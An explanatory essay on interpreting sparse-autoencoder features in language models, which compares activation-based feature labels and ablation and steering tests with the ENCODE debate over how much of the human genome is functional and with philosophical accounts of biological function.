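# Activation and function when interpreting features in AI models

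## Features, activations and interventions

A feature is a pattern in an AI model's internal activity that people can interpret as representing one thing, such as a word or a topic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a feature in a language model that is active, or fires, on the word "green" and in passages about the colour, many of them in computer code. The feature fired when the researchers asked the model for the colour of grass, and the model answered "Green". This alone does not show whether the model would have answered differently without the feature.

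When the researchers suppressed the feature, which they call Feature A, the answer stayed "Green". Suppressing Feature B, which fires on the same word and looks much the same by the usual descriptions, changed the answer to "Red". Feature A does affect the answer to a different question. When asked for the hex value of green, the six-character code that web pages use for a colour, the model outputs 00FF00, and suppressing Feature A changes this to 0000FF, which is blue. So a feature can fire on a prompt and have a sensible description without affecting the answer to that prompt.

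Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies features inside models, want to explain and control what models do, so they need to know which features affect a model's behavior. Geneticists have argued over a similar question, which parts of our DNA matter, since the ENCODE project, a large survey of the human genome, reported in 2012 that 80% of the genome has a biochemical function. Researchers test a feature by changing a model's computation partway through, so it helps to know roughly what a language model computes.

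### From text to probabilities

A language model takes in a text and gives a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It first looks up a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, for each token in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds to them in two steps. The attention step brings in information from other positions. For example, at the word "bank", it can bring in the fact that "river" came earlier. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) step works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large grid of numbers learned in training, applies a simple function to each result (setting negative ones to zero, for example), and multiplies by another grid to produce a vector of the original length. The numbers in the middle of this step are the model's neurons.

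Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has made its addition. Since every layer only adds, the vector at any depth is a running total of the starting vector and everything the layers so far have written. Researchers call this total the residual stream. They can add a little to it, or take a little away, and let the later layers carry on from there.

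After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more grid and gets a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three possible next tokens, with logits of 3 for "Green", 1 for "Red" and 0 for "Blue". Their probabilities are then about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If the logit of "Green" falls from 3 to 2, its probability falls to about 0.67, but "Green" is still the most likely token. An experiment that records only the model's answer would miss this change. Anthropic reports only answers, not probabilities, for the grass question, so suppressing Feature A may still have made "Green" somewhat less likely.

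### Superposition

Early work looked for meaning in single neurons, but many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated features is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than its vectors have numbers. If each feature needed its own number, a vector of 4,000 numbers could represent only 4,000 features. But a feature can also be a direction, which is a particular mixture of all the numbers. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Features in such directions interfere with each other slightly when they are present together. If each feature is rare, this seldom happens and has little effect on the model's performance. On this account, a single neuron responds to unrelated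 features because its activation depends on many of these directions.

Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several features can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. The standard tool for undoing superposition can produce readable features even where there is no superposition, so its success is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems.

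### Sparse autoencoders

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second and smaller network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It works on one place in the model at a time. Call the vector at that place, for one token, $x$. The SAE splits it up as

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, which is the same for every text. The number $f_i$ is the feature's activation, which measures how strongly the feature is present at this token. It is never negative, and for nearly all features it is zero. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset. The reconstruction error $\varepsilon$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce.

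An encoder computes the activations and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of robot-control models, writes out both with all their terms. In the notation used above they are

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the pattern for one feature, which the encoder compares with $x$. The vector $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets how strong the match must be before each feature counts as present, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions $d_i$. The decoder outputs the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and the error is $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$.

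A made-up example with a vector of two numbers and three features shows the arithmetic. Let $x = (2.0, 2.5)$, the offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ be zero, the encoder's patterns equal the directions, and every entry of $b_{\text{enc}}$ be $-0.5$.

| Feature | Direction $d_i$ | Match with $x$, minus 0.5 | Activation $f_i$ | Contribution $f_i d_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.6 | 2.6 | (2.08, 1.56) |
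| "plants" | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.3 | 0.3 | (−0.18, 0.24) |
| "digits" | (0, −1) | −3.0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to $\hat{x} = (1.9, 1.8)$, which leaves an error of $(0.1, 0.7)$. Two of the three features are active. The example also shows superposition on a small scale. The second number in $x$ goes up with "green" and with "plants" and down with "digits", so it can't be interpreted on its own.

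The grids come from training. In the standard version, training adjusts them to make the following quantity small on average over a great many vectors:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises activity, which pushes most activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The penalty also makes the remaining activations too small, a known defect that some newer designs avoid by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations and setting the rest to zero. The formula doesn't depend on what the language model later does with $x$. A direction is included in the dictionary because it helps copy vectors with little activity, and later layers might ignore it entirely. Researchers can check the dictionary as a whole by running the model on $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$ and measuring how much worse its predictions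 get, but this gives one figure for thousands of features together.

Real dictionaries are large. One public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, has about 32,000 features per layer, eight for every number in the vector. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) used a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2, about 32 of which are active at a time. The features in the paper's main SAEs for four models failed to reproduce between 4.5% and 27.5% of the variation in the models' activity at the points where the SAEs were applied.

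### Labels and their scores

An SAE identifies its features only by number. *DECODE* (2026) gives a typical size of 16,384 to 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect, so language models write most of the labels.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure for explaining features and scoring the explanations. For each feature, a program collects up to ten excerpts on which the feature fires most strongly, and five more from each quarter of its range of activations. A language model reads them and writes one sentence on what the feature responds to. A different model then gets that sentence and a set of new excerpts, up to 50 on which the feature fires and 50 on which it does not, and predicts which ones activate the feature. A harder version of the test takes the inactive excerpts from places where a similar feature fires. The score is the chance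 that the second model ranks an active excerpt above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In an older method, simulation, the second model predicts the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

Labels from this kind of process can be good. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a Llama 3.1 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms". It fired on "coffee", "espresso", and coffee words in German and Japanese, though it missed "portafilter" and "ristretto". But another feature, in a later layer, was labeled "references to coffee" and also fired on "coffin". It seems to respond to the letters "coff", which its label doesn't indicate.

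The scores are also less reliable than their precision suggests. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the steps of the scoring procedure on two models and compared the effect with that of changing the SAE's design. The procedure had the larger effect on all four scores they tried. For simulation on the smaller model, the random choice of example texts accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the SAE's design for less than 7%. For three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring features on one random draw of texts had no reliable overlap with the ten highest-scoring on another.

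Better scoring would fix that but leave a larger problem. These scores all measure where a feature fires, and none involves changing the model to see what happens, so a feature that has no effect on the model could score 1. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues in causal terms that a good label separates texts that activate the feature from texts that do not, but leaves the feature's causal role unconfirmed.

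In a test by Anthropic, a feature's top examples gave little indication of its effects. The researchers put together ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and the researchers asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to identify it. On a scale where 0 means always ranking the right feature first and random order would give 0.5, Claude scored 0.457 from the top examples alone, which is close to guessing. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the words that each feature directly promotes and the later features it connects to. Ten groups is a small sample, and Anthropic chose the features for looking alike, so the top examples may be more informative for an ordinary mix. *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses the problem by giving each feature one score for a description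 of what activates it and another for a description of what intervening on it does.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature's contribution while the model runs, most simply by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from $x$. The later layers then compute with what is left, and the researcher measures how the output differs from that of an unmodified run. The size of the difference depends partly on how the researcher removes the contribution.

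Steering adds to a feature's contribution while the model runs, usually by adding a multiple of $d_i$ to $x$. This works even where the feature was not active. The researcher again measures the change in the output.

In the made-up example, ablating "green" changes $x$ from $(2.0, 2.5)$ to $(-0.08, 0.94)$, and steering it up by 2 gives $(3.6, 3.7)$. Both interventions leave the error $\varepsilon$ in place, so only the feature changes. Steering can also push a feature down, which is how Anthropic suppressed the two green features. When Ronge and colleagues steered Llama's well-behaved coffee feature up, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they steered the "coff" feature down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". That feature's effect matched its activity, and only its label was wrong.

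In an example from Guo and colleagues, the feature whose activity correlated best with the model's answers had little effect on the output. Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method had ranked features by how closely their activity correlated with the model's answers on such questions. Ablating the top feature moved the probability only to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd feature changed the model's activity only a quarter as much but raised the probability to 0.403, so this feature had been making the right answer less likely. Guo and colleagues picked the case afterwards as an illustration, and on similar questions about Lebanon and Italy the same feature shifted the probability by less than 0.02. They also ran a systematic comparison, ablating sets of features on new prompts. The sets with the largest estimated effects changed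 the output more than the sets with the strongest correlations in all 28 combinations of model and task.

### Meanings of "feature"

Researchers use "feature" for several things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, from a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Confusing the two makes it easy to say that a model "has a feature for" something when researchers have only found a direction that fires on it. Joshi and colleagues use the word for any subspace of a model's internal activity, meaningful or not. Barez and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring that a feature's activation both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. By their definition, a direction that fires on "green" but affects nothing is not a feature, so researchers would have to answer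 the question about the grass before using the word.

From here on, a feature is a direction in a model's internal activity, usually one from an SAE, that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, whether or not the model uses it for anything. Its activation is the number $f_i$ at one point in a text, and the feature is active, or fires, when that number is above zero. Anthropic's green features also count, though they come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict MLP outputs instead of reconstructing a single vector.

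## The dispute over how much of the human genome is functional

The human genome has about three billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA, and about 1.2% of them code for proteins. Some of the rest controls when cells use which genes. Biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether most of the remainder is junk DNA, meaning DNA that does nothing for the organism.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute started ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, in 2003 to find all the functional parts of the genome. The project began with 1% of the genome and expanded to the whole genome in 2007.

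### What ENCODE measured

The ENCODE Project Consortium published its main results in *Nature* in September 2012 as *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome*. The results drew on 1,640 data sets and 147 cell types.

The researchers measured transcription, the copying of DNA into RNA, by sequencing the RNA in cells and tracing it to its place in the genome. To find where proteins attach to DNA, they used antibodies that stick to one protein and pull it out along with its DNA. Most of these proteins were transcription factors, which turn genes up or down. The researchers also studied chromatin, which is DNA wound around proteins called histones. They mapped where chromatin is open, using an enzyme that cuts DNA easily in those places, which often regulate genes. They also mapped chemical marks on histones, some of which tend to appear at active genes or at the sequences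 that control them. They ran few of these assays in every type of cell. The maps of protein binding, for instance, cover 119 proteins in 72 cell types.

The consortium counted a segment of DNA as functional if it encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA, or "displays a reproducible biochemical signature". One such signature in one cell type was enough. By this rule, 80.4% of the genome is functional. An SAE feature that fires on at least one text would pass a similar test.

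| What counts as a signal | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any of the signals | 80.4% |
| Transcription into RNA | 62% |
| Histone marks | 56.1% |
| Any signal except RNA and the broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Open chromatin | 15.2% |
| Regions where the tested proteins bind | 8.1% |
| Exact binding sites, by the strictest criteria | 8.5% |

The categories overlap, and the two broadest account for much of the total. Most of the transcribed DNA lies in or near known genes, much of it in introns, the stretches that cells cut out of an RNA before using it. Pooling cell types also raises the figures. Among the cell types that ENCODE studied most closely, open chromatin covered an average of 1.0% of the genome in each type and 3.9% across all of them combined.

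The consortium thought its percentages were too low, because it had tested only 119 of about 1,800 known transcription factors and related proteins. But it also gave a much smaller figure, about 20%, as a minimum. It took its strictest figure of 8.5%, doubled it to 17% on the assumption that it had found about half of all binding sites, and added 2.9% for the exons of protein-coding genes, the parts that remain after the introns are removed.

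The paper's abstract gave the 80% figure, and the press reported it too. *On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) recounts that a news article in Science announced a "eulogy for junk DNA" and that the editors of The Lancet described the DNA between genes as full of elements that control gene expression. Mainstream journalists also accepted the claim, according to Scientific American's *ENCODE, Apple Maps and function*, which praised a rebuttal by Dan Graur and co-workers at the University of Houston as devastating. Graur also criticized ENCODE at a conference in Chicago in July 2013. A profile of Graur in Science (2014) called ENCODE the biggest genomics project that the US National Institutes of Health had funded since the sequencing of the human genome.

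### From active DNA to functional DNA

Doolittle and Brunet first object to ENCODE's logic. ENCODE chose signals typical of known genes and regulatory sequences. Functional DNA tends to have these signals, but it doesn't follow that DNA with these signals is functional. Cells are noisy, and proteins will sometimes bind or start transcription where it makes no difference.

Some invented numbers show how large the gap could be. Suppose that 10% of the genome is functional and all of that is active, while 78% of the rest is active by accident. Then about 80% of the genome is active, as ENCODE found, and the chance that a piece of active DNA is functional is

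$$P(\text{functional}\mid\text{active}) = \frac{P(\text{active}\mid\text{functional})\,P(\text{functional})}{P(\text{active})} = \frac{1 \times 0.10}{0.80} \approx 0.13$$

ENCODE measured the denominator of this fraction. Calculating the fraction also requires knowing how often DNA without a function is active, which takes a separate experiment, for instance with random DNA.

There is good evidence that cells produce a lot of RNA they don't use. *The Case for Junk DNA* (Palazzo and Gregory, 2014) cites measurements in mouse cells, where newly made RNA comes from the DNA between genes almost as often as from exons. Very little of the RNA from between genes accumulates as finished transcripts. Most finished noncoding RNAs, apart from those made at some 9,000 conserved sites, are present at less than one copy per cell and only in the nucleus. Protein binding may not indicate function either,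 since experiments in many species have found only a small correlation between where transcription factors bind and how much RNA the genes produce.

Activity can still be evidence of function. In *Genomic indicators of gene function*, Cooper, Rojas López and colleagues (2026) measured how well various signals separate known genes from other DNA. They compared up to 1,000 segments from each type of gene with up to ten times as many segments of matching length from outside genes. For each signal, they computed a statistic that is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. The level of transcription scored between 0.36 and 0.82, depending on the type of gene and the samples. Conservation between species reached 0.84 for protein-coding genes but no more than 0.24 for long noncoding RNAs. Open chromatin and DNA methylation, a chemical modification of the DNA itself,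 scored only 0.12 to 0.32, which is no better than simple counts of the bases in a segment.

So a high level of transcription is good evidence for a gene, but finding some transcription somewhere is not. The comparison is less informative about open chromatin, because Cooper and colleagues tested only genes, and open chromatin often marks the switches that control them. The score for transcription may also be too high for long noncoding RNAs, since researchers discovered many of them by looking for RNA.

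### The onion test

An onion's genome has about 16 billion bases, five times as many as a human's. Palazzo and Gregory argue that if most DNA has a function for the organism, such as regulating genes or protecting against mutations, a theory of that function should explain why an onion needs five times as much DNA as a human.

Onions are only one example. Biologists have measured more than 200 salamander genomes, and all are between 4 and 35 times the size of ours. A lungfish genome is about 40 times the size of ours. The Japanese pufferfish genome is an eighth the size of ours but has roughly the same number of protein-coding genes. Biologists call this mismatch between genome size and apparent complexity the C-value paradox, and the geneticist Sean Eddy raised it against ENCODE in 2012.

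Much of the difference comes from transposable elements, sequences that can copy themselves to new places in the genome. They make up between a half and two-thirds of human DNA, mostly as old copies with too many mutations to move. An element that copies itself will spread even if it doesn't benefit the organism, which is enough to explain its presence. Some copies now act as regulatory sequences, but there is evidence of this for only a tiny minority.

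Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, reply that some species have large genomes because they carry extra sets of chromosomes. This is true, but it doesn't explain the onion's large genome, because the onion has the usual two sets. Other members of the onion's genus differ more than fourfold in genome size for reasons other than extra sets. Among mammals, Cooper and colleagues cite closely related vizcacha rats that are very similar but whose genomes differ twofold in size.

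A better reply is that DNA might be useful for its bulk. Species with more DNA tend to have larger cells and nuclei, so natural selection may favour a certain amount of DNA whatever its sequence. Doolittle and Brunet take this possibility seriously and think evolutionary biologists might have accepted a claim that the human genome needs its bulk. But ENCODE and its publicists were mostly thinking of gene regulation, which depends on sequence.

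The onion test is a good argument against theories that give most DNA a function in every species, but it doesn't establish how much of the human genome is junk. Humans could in principle have the right amount of DNA while lungfish have far too much, though the pufferfish's small genome makes this harder to believe.

### Mutational load

Palazzo and Gregory also argue from the mutation rate. Each child is born with between 70 and 150 new mutations, and the more of the genome is functional, the more of these mutations will fall where they can do harm. If too many are harmful, natural selection can't remove them as fast as they arrive, and they build up over generations until the species dies out.

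Let $\mu$ be the number of new mutations per child, $L$ the number of harmful ones that a population can bear, and $d$ the chance that a mutation in functional DNA does harm. The functional share $f$ of the genome must then satisfy

$$f \le \frac{L}{\mu\, d}$$

The traditional value for $L$ is about 1. If each child has 100 new mutations and every change to functional DNA is harmful, at most 1% of the genome can be functional. More recent models allow several slightly harmful mutations per generation, and statistical estimates of the number people sustain range from 2.1 to 10. Palazzo and Gregory use 10, which gives a limit of 10%. If 80% of the genome were functional in this strict sense, each child would have about 80 new harmful mutations.

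Arguments from population genetics have produced good estimates before. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), researchers used them to estimate that humans have about 30,000 genes, and 40,000 at most, long before anyone could count them. ENCODE's own catalogue has 20,687 protein-coding genes. Scaling up from the bacterium E. coli in proportion to genome size would have suggested three million.

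The argument is weakest in its value for $d$, the share of mutations in functional DNA that are harmful. A sequence can have a function and still tolerate most changes. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (*The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, 2025) estimate that only about 30% of mutations are harmful in promoters, the sequences where the transcription of a gene starts, and 9% in active enhancers, which increase gene activity from further away. If all functional DNA were like promoters, the limit would rise from 10% to about 33%. If it were all like active enhancers ($d = 0.09$), the formula would give more than 100% and so set no limit.

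That last result depends on counting every base of an enhancer as functional. Open regions in ENCODE's maps are several hundred bases long, while the motif that a transcription factor recognises is typically about ten. Counting only the motifs gives a small amount of functional DNA with a high $d$, while counting the whole region gives a large amount with a low $d$. Mutational load is therefore strong evidence against the idea that 80% of bases matter individually, but much weaker evidence against the idea that 80% of bases lie within some element that matters.

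### Conserved sequence

Harmful mutations tend to disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Over millions of years, DNA in which mutations do harm therefore changes less than other DNA, so researchers can identify it by comparing species. The ENCODE consortium itself cited estimates that selection preserves 3% to 8% of human bases. Palazzo and Gregory estimate that about 5% of the human genome is conserved between humans and other mammals. They allow another 4% for sequences that matter only in the human lineage, though they consider that figure doubtful.

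ENCODE's researchers found no sign of conservation across mammals in the newly identified RNAs, or in 17% to 90% of the binding sites and open regions, depending on the data set. In DNA that only primates have, they found that mutations within ENCODE elements were rarer in human populations than expected by chance, so selection probably acts on some of these elements. They accepted that the others may be neutral, with no effect on survival or reproduction.

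Mattick and Dinger think conservation is a poor measure of function. Researchers judge whether a sequence changes slowly by comparing it with DNA assumed to have no function, often old transposable elements. If some of those elements do have functions, the argument is circular. Mattick and Dinger add that regulatory DNA can change a lot and still work, so functional sequences may not look conserved.

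Di and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing people instead of species. Harmful mutations usually stay rare in a population, so an excess of rare variants is a sign of selection in recent human history. From this, they estimated how many new mutations reduce fitness, and by how much. They excluded DNA marked as inactive or tightly packed in ENCODE-style maps, which left noncoding regions covering 53% of the genome. About 17% of mutations in those regions were harmful. Multiplying the two gives their estimate that selection acts against 9.0% to 9.2% of mutations in the noncoding genome, or 7.7% after correcting for a bias found in simulations. A share of mutations isn't quite the same as a share of bases, because a base can mutate in several ways and only some of them may do harm.

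Di and colleagues define harm broadly, counting any mutation that lowers fitness by more than one part in 100,000, and most of the mutations they count are only weakly harmful. Palazzo and Gregory note that mutations behave as if they were neutral when their effect is smaller than one divided by the effective population size. That size has historically been about 10,000 for humans, so the threshold is about one part in 10,000, and some of the mutations in the 9% are below it.

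Mattick and Dinger were right that comparisons across species miss many functional sites. The 5% of noncoding sites most conserved across mammals contain only about 14% of the harmful mutations. At sites highly conserved in primates but not in mammals generally, about half of mutations are harmful in humans. Yet when Di and colleagues count all of these, the total is still around 9%. Their method is somewhat circular, since it uses inactive DNA as its neutral baseline and would overlook any function there. But ENCODE inferred function from activity, so finding function in inactive DNA would do little to support its 80% claim.

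### The defence of ENCODE

Mattick and Dinger argue that most of the genome is functional. They criticise the use of conservation and stress how precisely the genome's activity differs between cells and tissues, which they take as a sign of regulation. But accidental activity could also differ between tissues, because each cell type contains a different mix of transcription factors.

In 2014, Manolis Kellis and other ENCODE researchers made a more modest claim. They distinguished biochemical, evolutionary and genetic evidence, and argued that each "provides complementary information" (quoted in Doolittle and Brunet). Genetic evidence comes from altering a sequence and observing the effect on the cell or organism. It bears most directly on function, but an experiment can miss a sequence that has a backup or that matters only under unusual conditions. Evolutionary evidence can miss functions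 that arose recently. Biochemical evidence picks up noise, but it can identify the type of cell in which a sequence is active, which comparing genomes can't.

Combining biochemical and evolutionary evidence doesn't settle how much of the genome is functional. *A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) treats function as a hidden property of each position and estimates its probability from 22 measurements of both kinds. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method classifies a third of the genome as functional. It assumes that the measurements are independent once it is known whether the position is functional. But open chromatin, histone marks and transcription often occur together, so the method may count the same evidence more than once.

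The most practical defence is that the map helps researchers choose what to study. Large genetic studies of disease and other traits have found thousands of associated variants, and 88% of them lie in introns or between genes, where a list of proteins is little help. ENCODE found that 34% of the associated variants fall in open chromatin, compared with about 23% of human variants in general. The figures for regions bound by transcription factors are 12% and 6%. The consortium also inserted a random sample of predicted enhancers into mouse and fish embryos, next to a gene whose activity is easy to see. More than half switched the gene on, often in the tissue the map had suggested. This shows that these sequences can act as enhancers, but not that the human body relies on them in their usual places in the genome.

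The results of Di and colleagues also support this use of the map. Most mutations in ENCODE's predicted enhancers are neutral, but the enhancers cover more than 200 million bases, so together they have about twice as many weakly harmful mutations as all the sites where a mutation changes a protein. A geneticist who ignored the enhancers would miss a large part of the variation that matters, even though most of the bases in them are not functional.

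### Candidate elements

ENCODE now publishes a registry of "candidate cis-regulatory elements", which are stretches of DNA that probably regulate genes on the same chromosome. The version in *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes* (2020) has 926,535 human elements, covering 7.9% of the genome. *An expanded registry of candidate cis-regulatory elements* (2026) increases the number to 2.37 million. The registry includes only likely regulatory elements, while the older figure of 80.4% included any DNA that appeared in an RNA or carried a histone mark, so the 7.9% is not a correction of the 80.4%.

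However, the consortium changed its definition of a functional element. In 2012 a reproducible biochemical signature was sufficient. By 2020 the definition required a product or "biochemical activities with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation", so an element known only from its biochemical signals was at most a candidate. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes sites with these signals as candidate elements that "may serve functional roles". *A User's Guide to the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE)* (2011) had already given the project's goal as annotating candidate functional elements, but the 2012 summary dropped the word "candidate" when it assigned biochemical functions to 80% of the genome.

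Researchers who call an element a candidate accept that its activity is a reason to test it for function and that it might fail the test. They can accept this without agreeing that most of the genome is junk, because that claim also covers all the DNA outside the registry. A labeled SAE feature is a candidate in the same sense until someone intervenes on it.

According to the 2026 registry, functional assays have now profiled more than 90% of the human candidate elements. Profiling an element means collecting data on it, and the data can show that it does nothing. The assays also differ in what they can establish. In a reporter assay, researchers take a piece of DNA out of its normal surroundings and measure whether it increases the activity of a test gene. In a CRISPR experiment, they disrupt the element where it is and look for a change in the cell, which is closer to ablating a feature.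 Results can also depend on the type of cell. The registry reports thousands of newly identified silencers, which turn genes down but can act as enhancers in other cells.

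## Deciding what is being claimed about a feature

ENCODE and its critics disagreed partly because they used "function" differently. The consortium applied it to any DNA with a reproducible biochemical signature, while many critics applied it only to DNA that natural selection preserves. The sentence "this feature matters to the model" is similarly ambiguous. Philosophers of biology have two main accounts of function, which help separate the possible meanings.

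### Causal roles and selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but most people would say that only pumping is the heart's function.

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins defined a part's function as its causal role, meaning what it contributes to a capacity of a larger system. The heart's causal role in circulation is to pump. The definition doesn't depend on the part's history, and whoever studies the system chooses which capacity to explain. If they choose the body's ability to reveal a defect through a stethoscope, the heart's thumping also has a causal role.

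Larry Wright proposed an alternative in 1973, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it around 1990. On their account, a part's function is its selected effect, the effect that led natural selection to preserve it. Animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, while the noise their hearts made had no influence on this, so the heart's function is to pump.

Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, recommend that geneticists keep "function" for selected effects and use "effect", "activity" or "role" for everything else. A piece of DNA can have important effects that selection on the organism never favoured. The effect may be a by-product, like the thump of the heart, or the DNA may have spread because it copies itself, as transposable elements do. The DNA may also have become necessary by accident, as when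 introns that once cut themselves out of RNA came to depend on proteins that were at first present only by coincidence.

Doolittle and colleagues also describe "mere effects", which have no biological significance, such as the temperature at which a piece of DNA melts. Features have mere effects too. Even a random direction in a model's activity will match some texts better than others, and someone could list the texts it matches best.

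### Harmful DNA and harmful features

The ENCODE critic Dan Graur later wrote *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (2015) with Zheng and Azevedo, which sorts DNA into four classes by its selected effects.

| Class | Effect of selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal DNA | Preserves the sequence | Protein-coding genes |
| Indifferent DNA | Preserves its presence, but almost any sequence will do | Spacers |
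| Junk DNA | None | Genes that mutations have disabled without harm |
| Garbage DNA | Works against it | Sequences that have mutated to cause disease |

Garbage DNA lowers the fitness of its carriers but survives for a while because selection is slow and imperfect. Cells may transcribe DNA of any class, even garbage. Researchers can distinguish junk from indifferent DNA by deleting it. In one experiment they removed about 2.4 million bases from mice and found no difference in growth, lifespan, reproduction or other measures of health, so Graur and colleagues count those bases as junk.

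Features can also hurt performance. Removing one of the Gemma 2 features made the correct answer, "Turkish", more likely, so the feature made the model worse on that prompt, though it may help on others. A large change after ablation shows that a feature affects the output, and the direction of the change shows whether the feature was helping with the task.

### An objection from experimental practice

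Stephan Guttinger and Alan Love think the argument over definitions distracted from the real difficulties of ENCODE. In *modENCODE and the Elaboration of Functional Genomic Methodology*, they argue that researchers can't determine which experiments to do from either account of function.

Under the causal-role account, researchers divide a system into parts and find out what each part contributes. But the account doesn't specify where one part of a genome ends and the next begins, and experiments can miss a part that has a backup. The selected-effect account requires evidence about the past, which is often ambiguous. Kidneys filter blood, reabsorb water, secrete hormones and regulate blood pressure, and comparing species seldom shows which of these effects selection favoured. Guttinger and Love conclude that, under either definition, researchers measure function only through proxies such as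 conservation or protein binding.

Researchers need to know which conclusion a measurement supports, and vague wording makes that harder, even if a definition can't tell them how to run an experiment. In *The meanings of 'function' in biology* (Keeling, Garza and colleagues, 2019), four readers examined 42 uses of "function" and related words in 20 abstracts about newly evolved genes. They chose from five meanings: whether a sequence produces RNA or protein, what the product can do physically, what it interacts with, how it affects the organism, and how it affects populations over generations. All four independently chose the same single meaning for only 5 of the 42 uses. After discussing the text, they settled on one meaning for 26.

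### Five claims about a feature

A similar list for features can start from what a researcher would have to measure. The sample sentences below are about Anthropic's Feature A, which fires on "green". Anthropic's experiments support the first and third sentences, and the other three are hypothetical.

| Claim | Sample sentence | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It fires on X | "The feature fires on the word 'green'." | Activations on texts that contain X |
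| X can be read from it | "The feature's activation reveals whether a text mentions green." | Correct predictions on new texts, with and without X |
| Behaviour changes when it is altered | "Suppressing the feature changes the hex code for green." | Ablation or steering, compared with a control |
| It performs a stated operation | "The feature supplies the colour when the model converts a name into a hex code." | Interventions with results that this operation predicts and rival explanations don't |
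| Training kept it because of that operation | "Training kept the feature because it helped to predict hex codes." | Copies of the model from during training, or new training runs that block the feature |

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) offer five principles for getting from observations to an account of a mechanism. Researchers should treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron or a feature, as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information that a model represents from information it uses. They should also distinguish showing that a part makes a difference from showing what the part does. They should then work out how the parts depend on each other. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the unit if necessary. All five principles rest on another, that results depend on how researchers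 measure.

A feature that fires whenever X is present may also fire on much else. Llama's "coff" feature fires on both "coffee" and "coffin", so its activity alone doesn't show that a text is about coffee. Similarly, even if all functional DNA is active, some active DNA may not be functional. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict X from many numbers in a model's activity at once.

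**Reading and altering.** Information can be readable without the model using it. Joshi and colleagues explain this with a model's refusals of harmful requests. Let $h$ be the activity at some layer and $y$ whether the model refuses. A probe can show that

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

so the activity predicts refusal. But something in an earlier layer might influence both the activity and the refusal. An intervention replaces $h$ with a chosen value $\tilde h$ and measures $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h))$, where "do" means that the researcher set the value. If refusals change, then altering this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions. It doesn't follow that the layer is the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the result will hold for new kinds of prompts.

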